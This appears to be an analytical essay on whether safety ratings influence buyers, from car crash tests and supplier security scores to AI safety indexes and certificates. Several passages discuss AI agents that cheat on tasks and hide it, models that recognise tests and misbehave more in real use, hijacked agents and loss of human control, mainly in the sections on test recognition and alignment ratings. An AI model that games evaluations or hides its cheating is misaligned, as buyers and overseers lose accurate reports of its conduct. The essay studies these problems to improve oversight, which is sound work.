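People's stated concern for others depends partly on whom they picture. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* surveyed people in Britain and Japan about what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable collision. In Japan, 54.6% favoured saving pedestrians, and a majority said they would buy a car that did so. In Britain, 55.3% favoured saving the most lives, but about as many people were willing to buy a car that put its occupants first as one that saved the most lives.

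People in both countries shifted towards protecting family members when asked to imagine that their relatives would often be passengers or pedestrians. Nobody had to buy a car, so the survey can't show how much anyone would pay. But it does suggest that buyers might respond more strongly to a rating if they could imagine the harm happening to someone they know.

### Who bears the harm when AI fails

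AI failures differ greatly in how much of the harm falls on the customer. The last two in this table are most like a heavy car hitting a light one, in that more of the harm falls on other people.

| Failure | Who bears most of the harm | Who else it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The user who relies on them | A doctor's patients or a lawyer's clients |
| Leaked data | The customer | People whose details the customer held |
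| A hijacked agent | The business running it | People who receive its phishing emails |
| Help for an attacker | The attacker's victims | Other customers, if they become targets |
| Loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system | The public | The customer, as a member of the public |

For the first three failures, the customer's share of the harm may be well above the 10% that a selfish buyer needed in the worked example. If so, an accurate rating could change what even selfish buyers choose. When a model helps with attacks, most customers bear almost none of the harm, and a customer who wants to attack someone would prefer the less safe model.

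Loss of control could hurt everyone, including the buyer, but that risk gives each buyer almost no reason to pay for safety. If one person's choice of a safer model prevented $100 of expected harm spread evenly over eight billion people, that person's share of the benefit would be about a millionth of a cent.

Whether an AI system's mistakes mostly harm the buyer or other people depends on who the buyer is. A student who gets a wrong answer bears most of the consequences, but a hospital that passes one to a patient may bear little of the harm unless the patient complains, leaves or sues.

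The same flaw can also harm both the buyer and other people. An agent that cheats on a task and hides it harms the business that uses it, and the same tendency in a more capable system could endanger the public. If developers fixed the underlying tendency, customers who avoided cheating models for their own sake would also protect strangers, much as buyers of five-star cars do. But a developer might remove only the cheating that customers or raters notice, leaving the danger to everyone else unchanged.

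### Liability and insurance

Liability law could in principle make people take into account the harm they do to others. Anderson and Auffhammer explain that it mostly fails to do this for deaths in car crashes, because drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and even then few could afford to pay for a death. In 2010, 44 states set the minimum insurance at $25,000 or less for each person injured, which was less than half a percent of the $5.8 million value the US government placed on a life.

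The same limits apply to AI, and some are worse. An attack that used AI could cause more damage than the customer or even the developer could pay for. Its victims may not know which model the attacker used, and a court may put most of the blame on the attacker.

Making the developer liable can work even if customers never look at a rating. In the worked example, suppose the developer of the unsafe version had to pay for a tenth of the harm to other people, or $9.80 per user, and added this to the price. The safe version would then cost only 20 cents more than the unsafe one, and a selfish buyer would choose it for the $2 of protection.

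The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software and AI, even if the manufacturers weren't negligent. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, not companies, and doesn't cover purely financial losses. A claimant must also generally show that a defect caused the harm, which is easier when an AI system gives bad medical advice than when an unknown criminal uses one in an attack.

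Insurers could use safety ratings to set premiums. If an insurer charged $9 less to a business that used the safe version, that saving plus the $2 of protection would outweigh the extra $10. Some insurers may instead exclude harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business without cover has to pay claims itself, which gives it more reason to choose a safe model, unless the claims would be large enough to bankrupt it either way.

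## Do companies use security ratings to choose suppliers?

Many companies pay for ratings of how well their suppliers protect themselves against hackers, but there is hardly any evidence that these ratings decide who wins a contract. Buyers seem to use them mainly to screen candidates and monitor existing suppliers. The ratings are relevant to AI because organisations buy much of the AI sold, and some new AI ratings copy their format.

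Corporate buyers have a selfish reason to care about their suppliers' security, because an attack on a supplier can hurt them too. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, studied NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in June 2017 and halted work at companies such as the shipping line Maersk. They estimate that customers of eight large companies hit by the malware lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost.

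### How an outsider grades a company

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, two American companies, rate other companies' security using what they can observe from the internet. Bitsight (2026) works out which internet addresses belong to a company and looks there for signs such as outdated server software and traffic from infected machines, but does not try to break in. It sorts its findings into 26 measures. Signs of infected machines count for 27% of the score and file sharing by employees for 2.5%. The other 70.5% reflects how well the company follows good practice, such as fixing known flaws quickly.

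Bitsight adjusts for a company's size and ranks it against all the others. Scores currently run from 300 to 820, and past breaches lower a score, though the effect fades with time. Ranking keeps the scores stable, so a new virus that infects companies everywhere hardly changes the average. As with Morningstar's stars, a buyer learns which companies do better than others but not how safe any of them is.

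SecurityScorecard rates more than a million organisations from 0 to 100, with an A for 90 or more and an F for less than 60. It weights each type of problem by how closely it is associated with breaches (Sohval, 2024, *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*).

Bitsight acknowledges that it usually can't see how a company has set up its internal network. Small suppliers are even harder to rate. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) note in *Scoring the Unscorables* that internet scans often miss some of a company's addresses and that scan data is lacking for many small and medium-sized organisations.

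### The fairness principles of 2017

If a rater mistakenly assigns someone else's infected computer to a company, that company will get an undeserved low score. In June 2017 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* called for raters to let companies see and challenge their own ratings, whether or not they are customers. It also called for raters to test their methods against real outcomes and give notice before changing them. The 42 supporters included big banks, Microsoft, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard.

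The principles did not end the complaints. Forrester's *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay* reports that rated companies still objected to wrongly attributed assets and to tedious disputes in which the rater has all the power. Bitsight says that correcting its list of a company's addresses usually leaves the rating unchanged. Even if that is true on average, errors in the list can still lower an individual supplier's score.

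Raters also keep their exact formulas secret, even though the principles call for "sufficient transparency". This makes it hard for a company to predict how much a repair would raise its score, according to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026). If the rater answered many such questions exactly, the company could work out the formula. The paper proposes giving approximate answers, with a warning when they are unreliable.

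The principles also discourage raters from publicising individual ratings, and Bitsight forbids its customers from publicising them. Supplier scores are therefore less public than crash-test stars, and a company can't easily advertise a good score.

### Do the scores predict breaches?

Companies with low scores have more breaches, but most of the evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the ratings. In *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight ratings at the start of each year with the incidents its clients reported that year. The study covered 12,000 organisations between 2018 and 2021, with an incident rate of 2.35% a year.

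The first two columns below come from the study. The others are illustrative and assume that the best-rated suppliers have a 1.5% chance of an incident each year and that an incident costs the customer $200,000.

| Bitsight rating | Risk compared with the top group | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected yearly cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 | 1.5% | $3,000 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 | 1.65% | $3,300 |
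| 650–700 | 1.5 | 2.25% | $4,500 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 | 4.8% | $9,600 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 | 7.2% | $14,400 |

On these assumptions, a buyer who cared only about expected cost would choose the worst-rated supplier over the best-rated one if doing so saved more than $11,400 a year. The difference between the top two groups is worth only $300. A buyer who fully believed the ratings could therefore still have good reason to ignore them in most choices between decent suppliers.

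Four of the rating's components predicted incidents better than the overall rating did, and the best of them was how quickly a company fixed known flaws. Bitsight had given those components too little weight and planned to change this. Some of the rating's predictive power may come from its penalty for past breaches, which a buyer could often learn about from the news.

Marsh McLennan did not give Bitsight access to its claims data, which made it harder for Bitsight to influence the result. But the two companies were commercial partners, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity*, and Marsh McLennan does not disclose who paid for the study. S&P Global also reports that Bitsight's ratings predict breaches, in research on investment tools developed in partnership with Bitsight. Jacobs, who worked for Bitsight, and Forrest found in *Risky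 Business* (2019) that several weaknesses visible from outside were correlated with more infected machines at nearly 37,000 organisations.

SecurityScorecard's own figure is larger. Sohval reports that companies with an F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as companies with an A. However, SecurityScorecard has used machine learning to fit its weights to past breaches, and a formula fitted this way usually predicts those breaches better than new ones.

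Gallagher Re's *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers* describes a 2024 comparison of Bitsight's data with insurance claims. The reinsurance broker, which calls its analysis independent, found that the data could help insurers reduce their losses. It has more reason than Bitsight to want an honest answer, because its clients lose money when predictions are wrong.

Caramancion, Keskin and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, compared several security raters' reports on one organisation and found that the scores were similar but did not fully agree. So a supplier near a buyer's minimum score could pass with one rater and fail with another.

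### What buyers and insurers do with a score

Before signing a contract, a procurement team can use security ratings to drop weak candidates or to ask them to fix particular problems. It can also write a minimum rating into the contract and ask for an alert if the supplier's rating later falls. In Europe, the Digital Operational Resilience Act encourages the use of such alerts by requiring financial companies to monitor the risks from their technology suppliers continuously, though a bank can meet that requirement without replacing a supplier.

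Insurers use the scores too. Marsh McLennan's study reports that insurers using Bitsight's data underwrite more than half of the world's cyber insurance premiums. Captive International's *Gallagher Re unveils new cyber white paper* reports that outside scans are especially good at identifying the worst 20% of risks. A growing minority of insurers now look at separate risk factors instead of using the overall score to check questionnaires. Car buyers, by contrast, responded to the overall award and ignored the detailed grades.

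An insurer that charges suppliers more if they have a poor security rating gives them a reason to improve even if no customer leaves. But RUSI, a British security think tank, found only limited evidence that cyber insurance improves security.

### Does the better-rated supplier win?

No published study appears to have measured how much a higher security score raises a supplier's chance of winning a contract. Forrester, which advises companies on technology, had not seen a customer turn down a supplier specifically because of a poor rating. Its clients liked the scores partly because they made it easier to start talking about security. Forrester's page is undated, and the firm's clients may not be typical, but they are the large companies most likely to buy ratings.

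Surveys suggest that security matters a great deal to companies when they choose suppliers. According to The Paypers, nearly 80% of respondents in one survey had ended a business relationship, or would decline one, because of a supplier's cybersecurity performance. This figure combines people who had acted with people who only said they would. "Performance" could also mean an actual breach, and respondents relied on questionnaires and site visits to judge it.

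The evidence that customers react to real incidents is better. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers affected by NotPetya became more likely to drop the suppliers it had hit and find new ones. These customers had just lost money, whereas a low score only indicates a possible loss, which will probably not happen that year.

*Vendor selection in the wake of data breaches* (2024) used 12 years of data on American hospitals to compare those that had a breach with similar ones that did not. After a breach, hospitals tended to replace their electronic medical records supplier with a leading company. The effect was short-lived, and it was weaker where the hospital and its supplier had worked together for longer. Changing a records system is expensive and disruptive, so a rating alone would probably lead fewer hospitals to switch than a breach did.

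Publicity can also make companies improve without any measured change in their sales. In *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, He, Lee and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment on 7,919 American organisations, using the spam they sent out as a sign of infected computers. One group got a private report that ranked them against their peers, a second got a similar report and learned that anyone could look up the results on a public website, and a third was told nothing.

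Brooks writes in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* that the private reports had no effect over the next six months. In the public group, the worst quarter of spammers cut their spam by a third. Pennsylvania's heart surgeons seem to have improved mostly because they learned how they compared with their peers, but here that knowledge was not enough. The ban on publicising security ratings may protect companies from unfair embarrassment but also remove the pressure that worked in this experiment.

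### Scores that rank and certificates that admit

Buyers often ask for a certificate, either alongside a score or instead of one. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a supplier's security controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an outside certifier checks whether a company meets it. The supplier pays for both, which creates the same conflict of interest as in bond ratings.

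Suppose five companies bid for a contract that requires ISO 27001 certification. The buyer rejects the two that don't have it, whatever their price. The other three compete on price and features, so the one with the best security gains nothing from exceeding the standard.

A buyer who ranks bidders might instead use

total = 0.6 × price score + 0.3 × features score + 0.1 × security score.

A supplier that is 20 points ahead on security gains two points overall. A rival can cancel this with a price score about 3.3 points higher. When buyers rank suppliers by overall score, every improvement in security helps a supplier, but only slightly unless security has a large weight. An entry requirement has a much larger effect on suppliers that fall short, because it excludes them, but it has no effect on the rest.

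Buyers can use a security rating to compare suppliers, or they can make it an entry requirement by setting a minimum score, such as a minimum Bitsight score. A requirement can change what suppliers do even if every serious bidder meets it and buyers go back to choosing on price. Since 2014, for example, the British government has required a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials for some contracts, so companies that want those contracts have to get it.

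### Security labels for connected devices

Consumers say they value security labels on devices such as cameras and smart speakers. In a choice experiment in Britain, labels made people more likely to choose a device and willing to pay more for it (Johnson and colleagues, 2020, *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay*).

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly. The participants were willing to pay significantly more for better security and privacy. They most valued having the company store their data without identifying them, and least valued a second login step, mainly because it is a nuisance, even though it makes an account much harder to break into. Buyers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which protections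 a rating should reward.

Singapore introduced a four-level security label in 2020. The lower two levels rely largely on the maker's own declarations, while the upper two require laboratory testing. The label is voluntary for most devices, but home internet routers must meet at least the lowest level, so people who buy one get that minimum even if they never look at the label.

No products carrying the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for internet-connected consumer devices, had been sold by the start of 2026, so its effect on sales could not yet be studied. The Federal Communications Commission approved the label in March 2024 and picked UL Solutions, a testing company, to lead the programme. In 2025 the commission began investigating the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions withdrew that December, leaving the programme without a lead administrator. A presidential order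 of June 2025 had told regulators to require the mark on any of these devices sold to the federal government from January 2027.

### Ratings made for companies that buy AI

Customers can learn little about how an AI model behaves from an ordinary security score. A developer could protect its servers perfectly and still sell an agent that cheats on tasks and hides the cheating.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, launched RiskRubric in September 2025. It gives AI models themselves letter grades for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Procurement teams will find this format familiar. But companies that sell AI security products helped build it, and a model's reputation is different from its behaviour.

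Microsoft ranks models by safety, as well as by quality, cost and speed, in the catalogue where its cloud customers choose them. Developers therefore see the safety rating while they are choosing a model, as they do with the Artificial Analysis index. Microsoft also sells its own models and those of OpenAI, in which it has a large stake, so it profits from sales of models it ranks.

Certificates for AI mostly follow the pattern of older security certificates. ISO 42001, published in 2023, covers the management of AI roughly as ISO 27001 covers information security. A certified company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but certification does not guarantee that its model behaves well. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites in its blueprint for insuring agents.

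Governments can set conditions that private buyers would struggle to impose. A July 2025 US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. This is an entry requirement, like the government bans on DeepSeek, and it gives developers no advantage for being safer than their rivals.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether RiskRubric, Microsoft's rankings or the AI certificates have changed which product a company bought. Surveys from those years suggest one obstacle is that companies often don't fully know which of their suppliers use AI. MBA NewsLink's *Ncontracts* (2026) reports on a survey of 173 people working in finance, who ranked AI and cybersecurity as their joint top concern about suppliers. Yet 72% were only partly aware of which of their suppliers used AI, and none felt extremely confident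 about managing the risk. Ncontracts sells software for managing suppliers, so it benefits from such worries, but the problem is plausible. A bank can't use a model's safety grade to choose customer-service software if it doesn't know which model the software runs on.

Companies may use AI ratings in purchasing more to meet compliance requirements than out of curiosity. KPMG's *Third-party risk management* (2026), a survey of 851 organisations, found that regulation and cyber risk were the main influences on how companies manage their suppliers. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator needs evidence that it checked a supplier, and an acceptable certificate will often provide that as well as the highest score would. Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) found that some buyers of the older security ratings were asking how the underlying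 data could help them reduce risk. AI customers could use such data to decide which tasks to give an agent and what to let it access, instead of choosing a different supplier.

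## Could ratings make alignment something that buyers select for?

Ratings could probably lead buyers to select for the parts of alignment that affect their own work, such as whether an agent cheats on a task. They are much less likely to influence how a model behaves when nobody is checking, because raters can't yet measure that behavior well and most buyers have little selfish reason to pay for it.

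### Why competition might reward alignment

Anthropic has most openly stated the hope that buyers will select for alignment. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a "race to the top" in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". It calls building trustworthy systems a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a commercial reason to expect buyers to select for alignment: "Businesses value trust and reliability" (quoted in Kahn 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). He also argues that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling consumers' attention to advertisers, which rewards addictive products.

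Customers could select for alignment out of self-interest if misaligned behavior, such as cheating, costs them money. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month, and each task on which the agent cheats costs $5 to find and redo. An agent that cheats 4% of the time costs the company an extra $2,000 a month, and one that cheats 50% of the time costs it an extra $25,000. The company should avoid the second agent unless it saves more than $23,000 a month in other ways. Gray Swan found gaps about this large between current models in its tests, so buyers could estimate how much the difference would cost them. They would need a rating to do so, because an agent that hides its cheating looks just like one that did the job properly.

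Some customers seem to look for safety. A Salesforce manager told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its rivals. But Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance, above all at coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for its code, and Microsoft chose it for some office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Claude's customers paid considerably more than rival models cost, but nobody has worked out how much of that premium was for safety.

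Customers can also get faults fixed by complaining, but only the faults they notice. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that is mostly sceptical of Anthropic's idea, gives the example of a chief executive who promised some same-day fixes to an untrustworthy model on a Sunday.

### Why it might not

Max Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the company index. In *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee, 2025), he said AI companies are in a race to the bottom and "just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety". In *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026), he said all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. Tegmark campaigns for regulation and Anthropic sells AI, so each has a reason to favour its own account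 of the market.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) uses Akerlof's model of the used-car market to explain why AI companies lack an incentive to invest in safety. Buyers can't tell a carefully tested system from a risky one with the same marketing, so they discount both companies' claims equally. The careful company then can't charge more to cover the cost of its safety staff. The paper proposes independent certification, which would let buyers and investors favour the safer system.

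A simulation in *Toolflation* (2026) produced a market of this kind. AI agents wrote descriptions of software tools, and other agents chose between the tools without being able to check the descriptions. Exaggeration stayed mild in 16 of the 20 markets. Where it became severe, buyers chose by position in the list. They picked the most capable tool less than a fifth of the time, and tools that could answer almost nothing between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. A human purchasing manager might have been harder to fool, or might have tried the tool before choosing it.

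Customers sometimes push developers towards weaker safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about cost, data sharing and refusals. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. If Anthropic removed only mistaken interventions, the models became more useful without becoming more dangerous. But customers notice mistaken refusals and don't see the attacks that correct refusals prevent, so their complaints only push developers to weaken safeguards.

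Developers don't always give way to this pressure. The same week, OpenAI announced that it would initially limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

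### Following alignment along the chain

The first section set out five conditions for a rating to change a purchase: buyers must see it, understand it, care about it, learn from it about a real difference between systems, and have an acceptable alternative.

Many buyers don't see AI ratings of any kind. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models by ability. Five knew little or nothing about them, and seven chose models mainly on other people's recommendations. Eight people recruited largely through one Canadian university can't represent all buyers. Still, if computer scientists don't check capability rankings, most other people are unlikely to check safety ratings.

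A figure such as "cheated in 4% of tasks" is easy to understand, but an overall grade for a company is harder to use because it combines things like whistleblowing policies and test results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes the index as more useful for judging how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking products.

Businesses have good reason to care whether an agent cheats on their work, but little selfish reason to care whether a future system escapes human control.

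Ratings show large differences in how often models cheat, but much smaller differences between the leading companies' plans for controlling very capable AI. Nobody knows how much today's models differ when no one is checking them.

Alternatives are the least of the problems, because several companies sell models of similar ability.

Misbehaviour that harms the customer can therefore meet all five conditions, if someone puts the rating where buyers will see it. Hidden misbehaviour that harms other people fails two of them, because most buyers have little reason to care and no rating can reliably show them a difference between systems.

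Customers who choose models that cheat less could also be selecting for alignment they can't observe, but only if developers fix the underlying tendency to cheat. If one developer makes its agent more honest and another's agent learns to cheat only where nobody looks, customers will see the same improvement in both and reward both equally.

### When a model recognises a test

Raters can try to measure hidden behaviour by giving a model a chance to misbehave and watching what it does. This only works if the model behaves as it would in real use, and recent models are good at telling tests from real use.

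Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. If you picked one transcript of each kind at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

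In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer gap when they had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations.

Both experiments asked the models directly, so they measure what models can recognise, not how they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognising a test and behaving differently in one can diverge substantially, so a model may notice a test and still behave as normal.

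If a model behaves differently when it classifies a task as a test, its score can badly mislead buyers. Suppose model A cheats on 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 10% of the rest. It classifies 90% of tests correctly, but also classifies 5% of real tasks as tests. Model B cheats on 4% of tasks, however it classifies them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate in the test | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% | 4% |
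| Cheating rate in real use | 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6% | 4% |

A buyer who trusted the test would choose model A and get more than twice as much cheating. A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model might behave worse if it concludes that nothing it does there has real consequences. Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. This would warn buyers that a score might be wrong, but not tell them the right score.

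Williams and colleagues tried a more realistic test. They took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the last reply with one written by a new model. They used these replies to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after the model's release. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions for banned content, such as sexual material, were right 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Many public safety ratings also rely on deliberately difficult prompts, but this result concerns successive OpenAI models and may not apply to comparisons between companies.

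Outside raters don't have OpenAI's conversations. When the researchers used a public collection of older chats instead, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable.

Rare failures are even harder to test for. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure. Dario Amodei acknowledged the general problem in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said of testing models before release that "there's no way to be sure".

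### When a higher score is only luck

Even a test that models can't recognise will give slightly different results depending on which tasks it includes. If ten equally good models take the same test, one will usually come first, mainly because the tasks suited it. The winner's score therefore tends to overstate how good that model is.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this using the results of 173 AI models on 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and re-ranked the models on each one. Two models had tied for first place with 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the new rankings, and the third-placed model came first in 26%. The researchers could not confidently separate the top 13 models. They estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the top score. The record rose 13 times in 2025, typically by 0.8 points, so many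 of the announced improvements were smaller than the estimated effect of luck.

This was a test of ability, but the same arithmetic applies to safety. If two models each misbehave in about 5% of 500 independent tasks, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 2.7 points:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.027.

A buyer should not pay more for a model that scores 96% than for one that scores 95% on such a test. Showing that a one-point gap is real would take about 3,650 tasks for each model, though fewer if both models tend to fail the same tasks. The comparison is even less reliable if the buyer picks the top scorer from dozens of models, because that model is more likely to have been lucky.

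Xu and colleagues propose publishing the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, and grouping models that the test can't distinguish. Developers would have fewer record scores to advertise, and buyers could choose within a group on price or speed without giving up any safety that the test can detect.

### How developers have responded to ratings

Five of the eight companies that the company index graded in December 2025 answered its survey, more than ever before (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the response shows companies care (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). But he has an interest in the index's success, and answering a survey is an easy way to improve a grade.

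The increase hasn't continued. Five companies again answered for the summer 2026 edition, but this time out of nine, and for the first time xAI was not among them. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, which did answer, rose from sixth to fourth. Some of this movement may reflect what the companies disclosed rather than how safe they were.

Five companies, including xAI, have also published fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The index includes advice for each company on raising its score, which could have influenced the frameworks' content, but the deadlines better explain their timing.

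A pledge to pause is the promise that matters most for extreme risks, and the four companies that weakened or dropped theirs hold the top four places in the index. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. When all the leaders weaken or drop their pledges, a customer who compares them sees little reason to switch, even if experts lower all their ratings. Customers were also never likely to defend these pledges, which mainly protect other people.

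The index may have slowed this retreat, but nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. The survey answers are the only change that clearly came from it. The index may also work by showing developers how they compare with their peers, as report cards did for heart surgeons, but the evidence so far is Tegmark's own account.

Developers also copy each other without any rating. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies "all followed suit" within months of Anthropic's first policy for managing the risks of more capable models. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months to publish its own policy.

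A poorly rated company can dispute the rating method instead of improving. Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to judging a finished product by the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

### Designs that might work

Four designs could give ratings more influence. They leave the buyer with different amounts of choice.

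| Design | Who decides | What it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scores in model menus | The buyer | Misbehaviour that harms the buyer | Buyers can ignore the scores |
| Minimum scores in procurement | The organisation, on behalf of its staff | Use of clearly worse models | Weak models can pass by luck |
| Insurance prices | The buyer, at a price the insurer sets | Harm that leads to claims | Rare disasters have no claims history |
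| Mandatory tests before release | The government | Harm to outsiders as well as customers | Models may recognise the tests |

Menus are the easiest to change. Microsoft and Artificial Analysis already show developers safety scores while they compare models, and seven of the eight researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed wanted to see costs there too. A menu could put a warning on the worst models instead of ranking the best ones, whose scores may differ only by chance. Erlei and colleagues argue that even a simple badge can stop people adopting harmful AI systems, if it reliably identifies the poor ones. The order of the list may matter as much as the badge. If buyers who can't judge quality pick whatever comes first, as the agents did in *Toolflation*, listing safer models first would influence even people who never read a score. This would also give whoever runs the menu considerable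 power over sales.

A minimum score requires one informed decision by an organisation instead of many by its employees. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts high demand for certificates in government and regulated fields such as health. It also suggests that an auditor could check whether a cloud company runs only agents that meet safety standards, which would affect all of that company's customers at once.

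A minimum score needs a limit on retakes. If a model that should fail has a 30% chance of passing each time, a developer that can submit it five times has an 83% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7^5). Counting every attempt would prevent this, as long as the rater also counts slightly altered versions as attempts by the same model.

If insurers used the ratings to set premiums, the ratings could influence buyers who never read them. Insurance suits failures that happen often enough to produce claims, such as agents deleting files. Insurers have no past claims to help them price a kind of failure that has never happened, and they have no reason to charge for harm that their customers won't have to pay for.

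With mandatory tests, the government decides which models companies may sell instead of leaving the choice to buyers, so the tests can protect outsiders even when customers don't care about their safety. *Don't rely on a race to the top* argues for using both competition and regulation, with competition improving the best developers and regulation "lifting up the floor" for the rest. Tegmark similarly argues that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

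A government test could be as easy to recognise as a private one, and a government can demand evidence that private raters can't get. For example, it could require each developer to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in various ways, then report how often it did after release. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish such forecasts and the results. A bad forecast would show up within weeks, whereas an undeserved safety grade might go unnoticed for years. Independent inspectors would have to check the counts, since the developer would otherwise be checking its own results.
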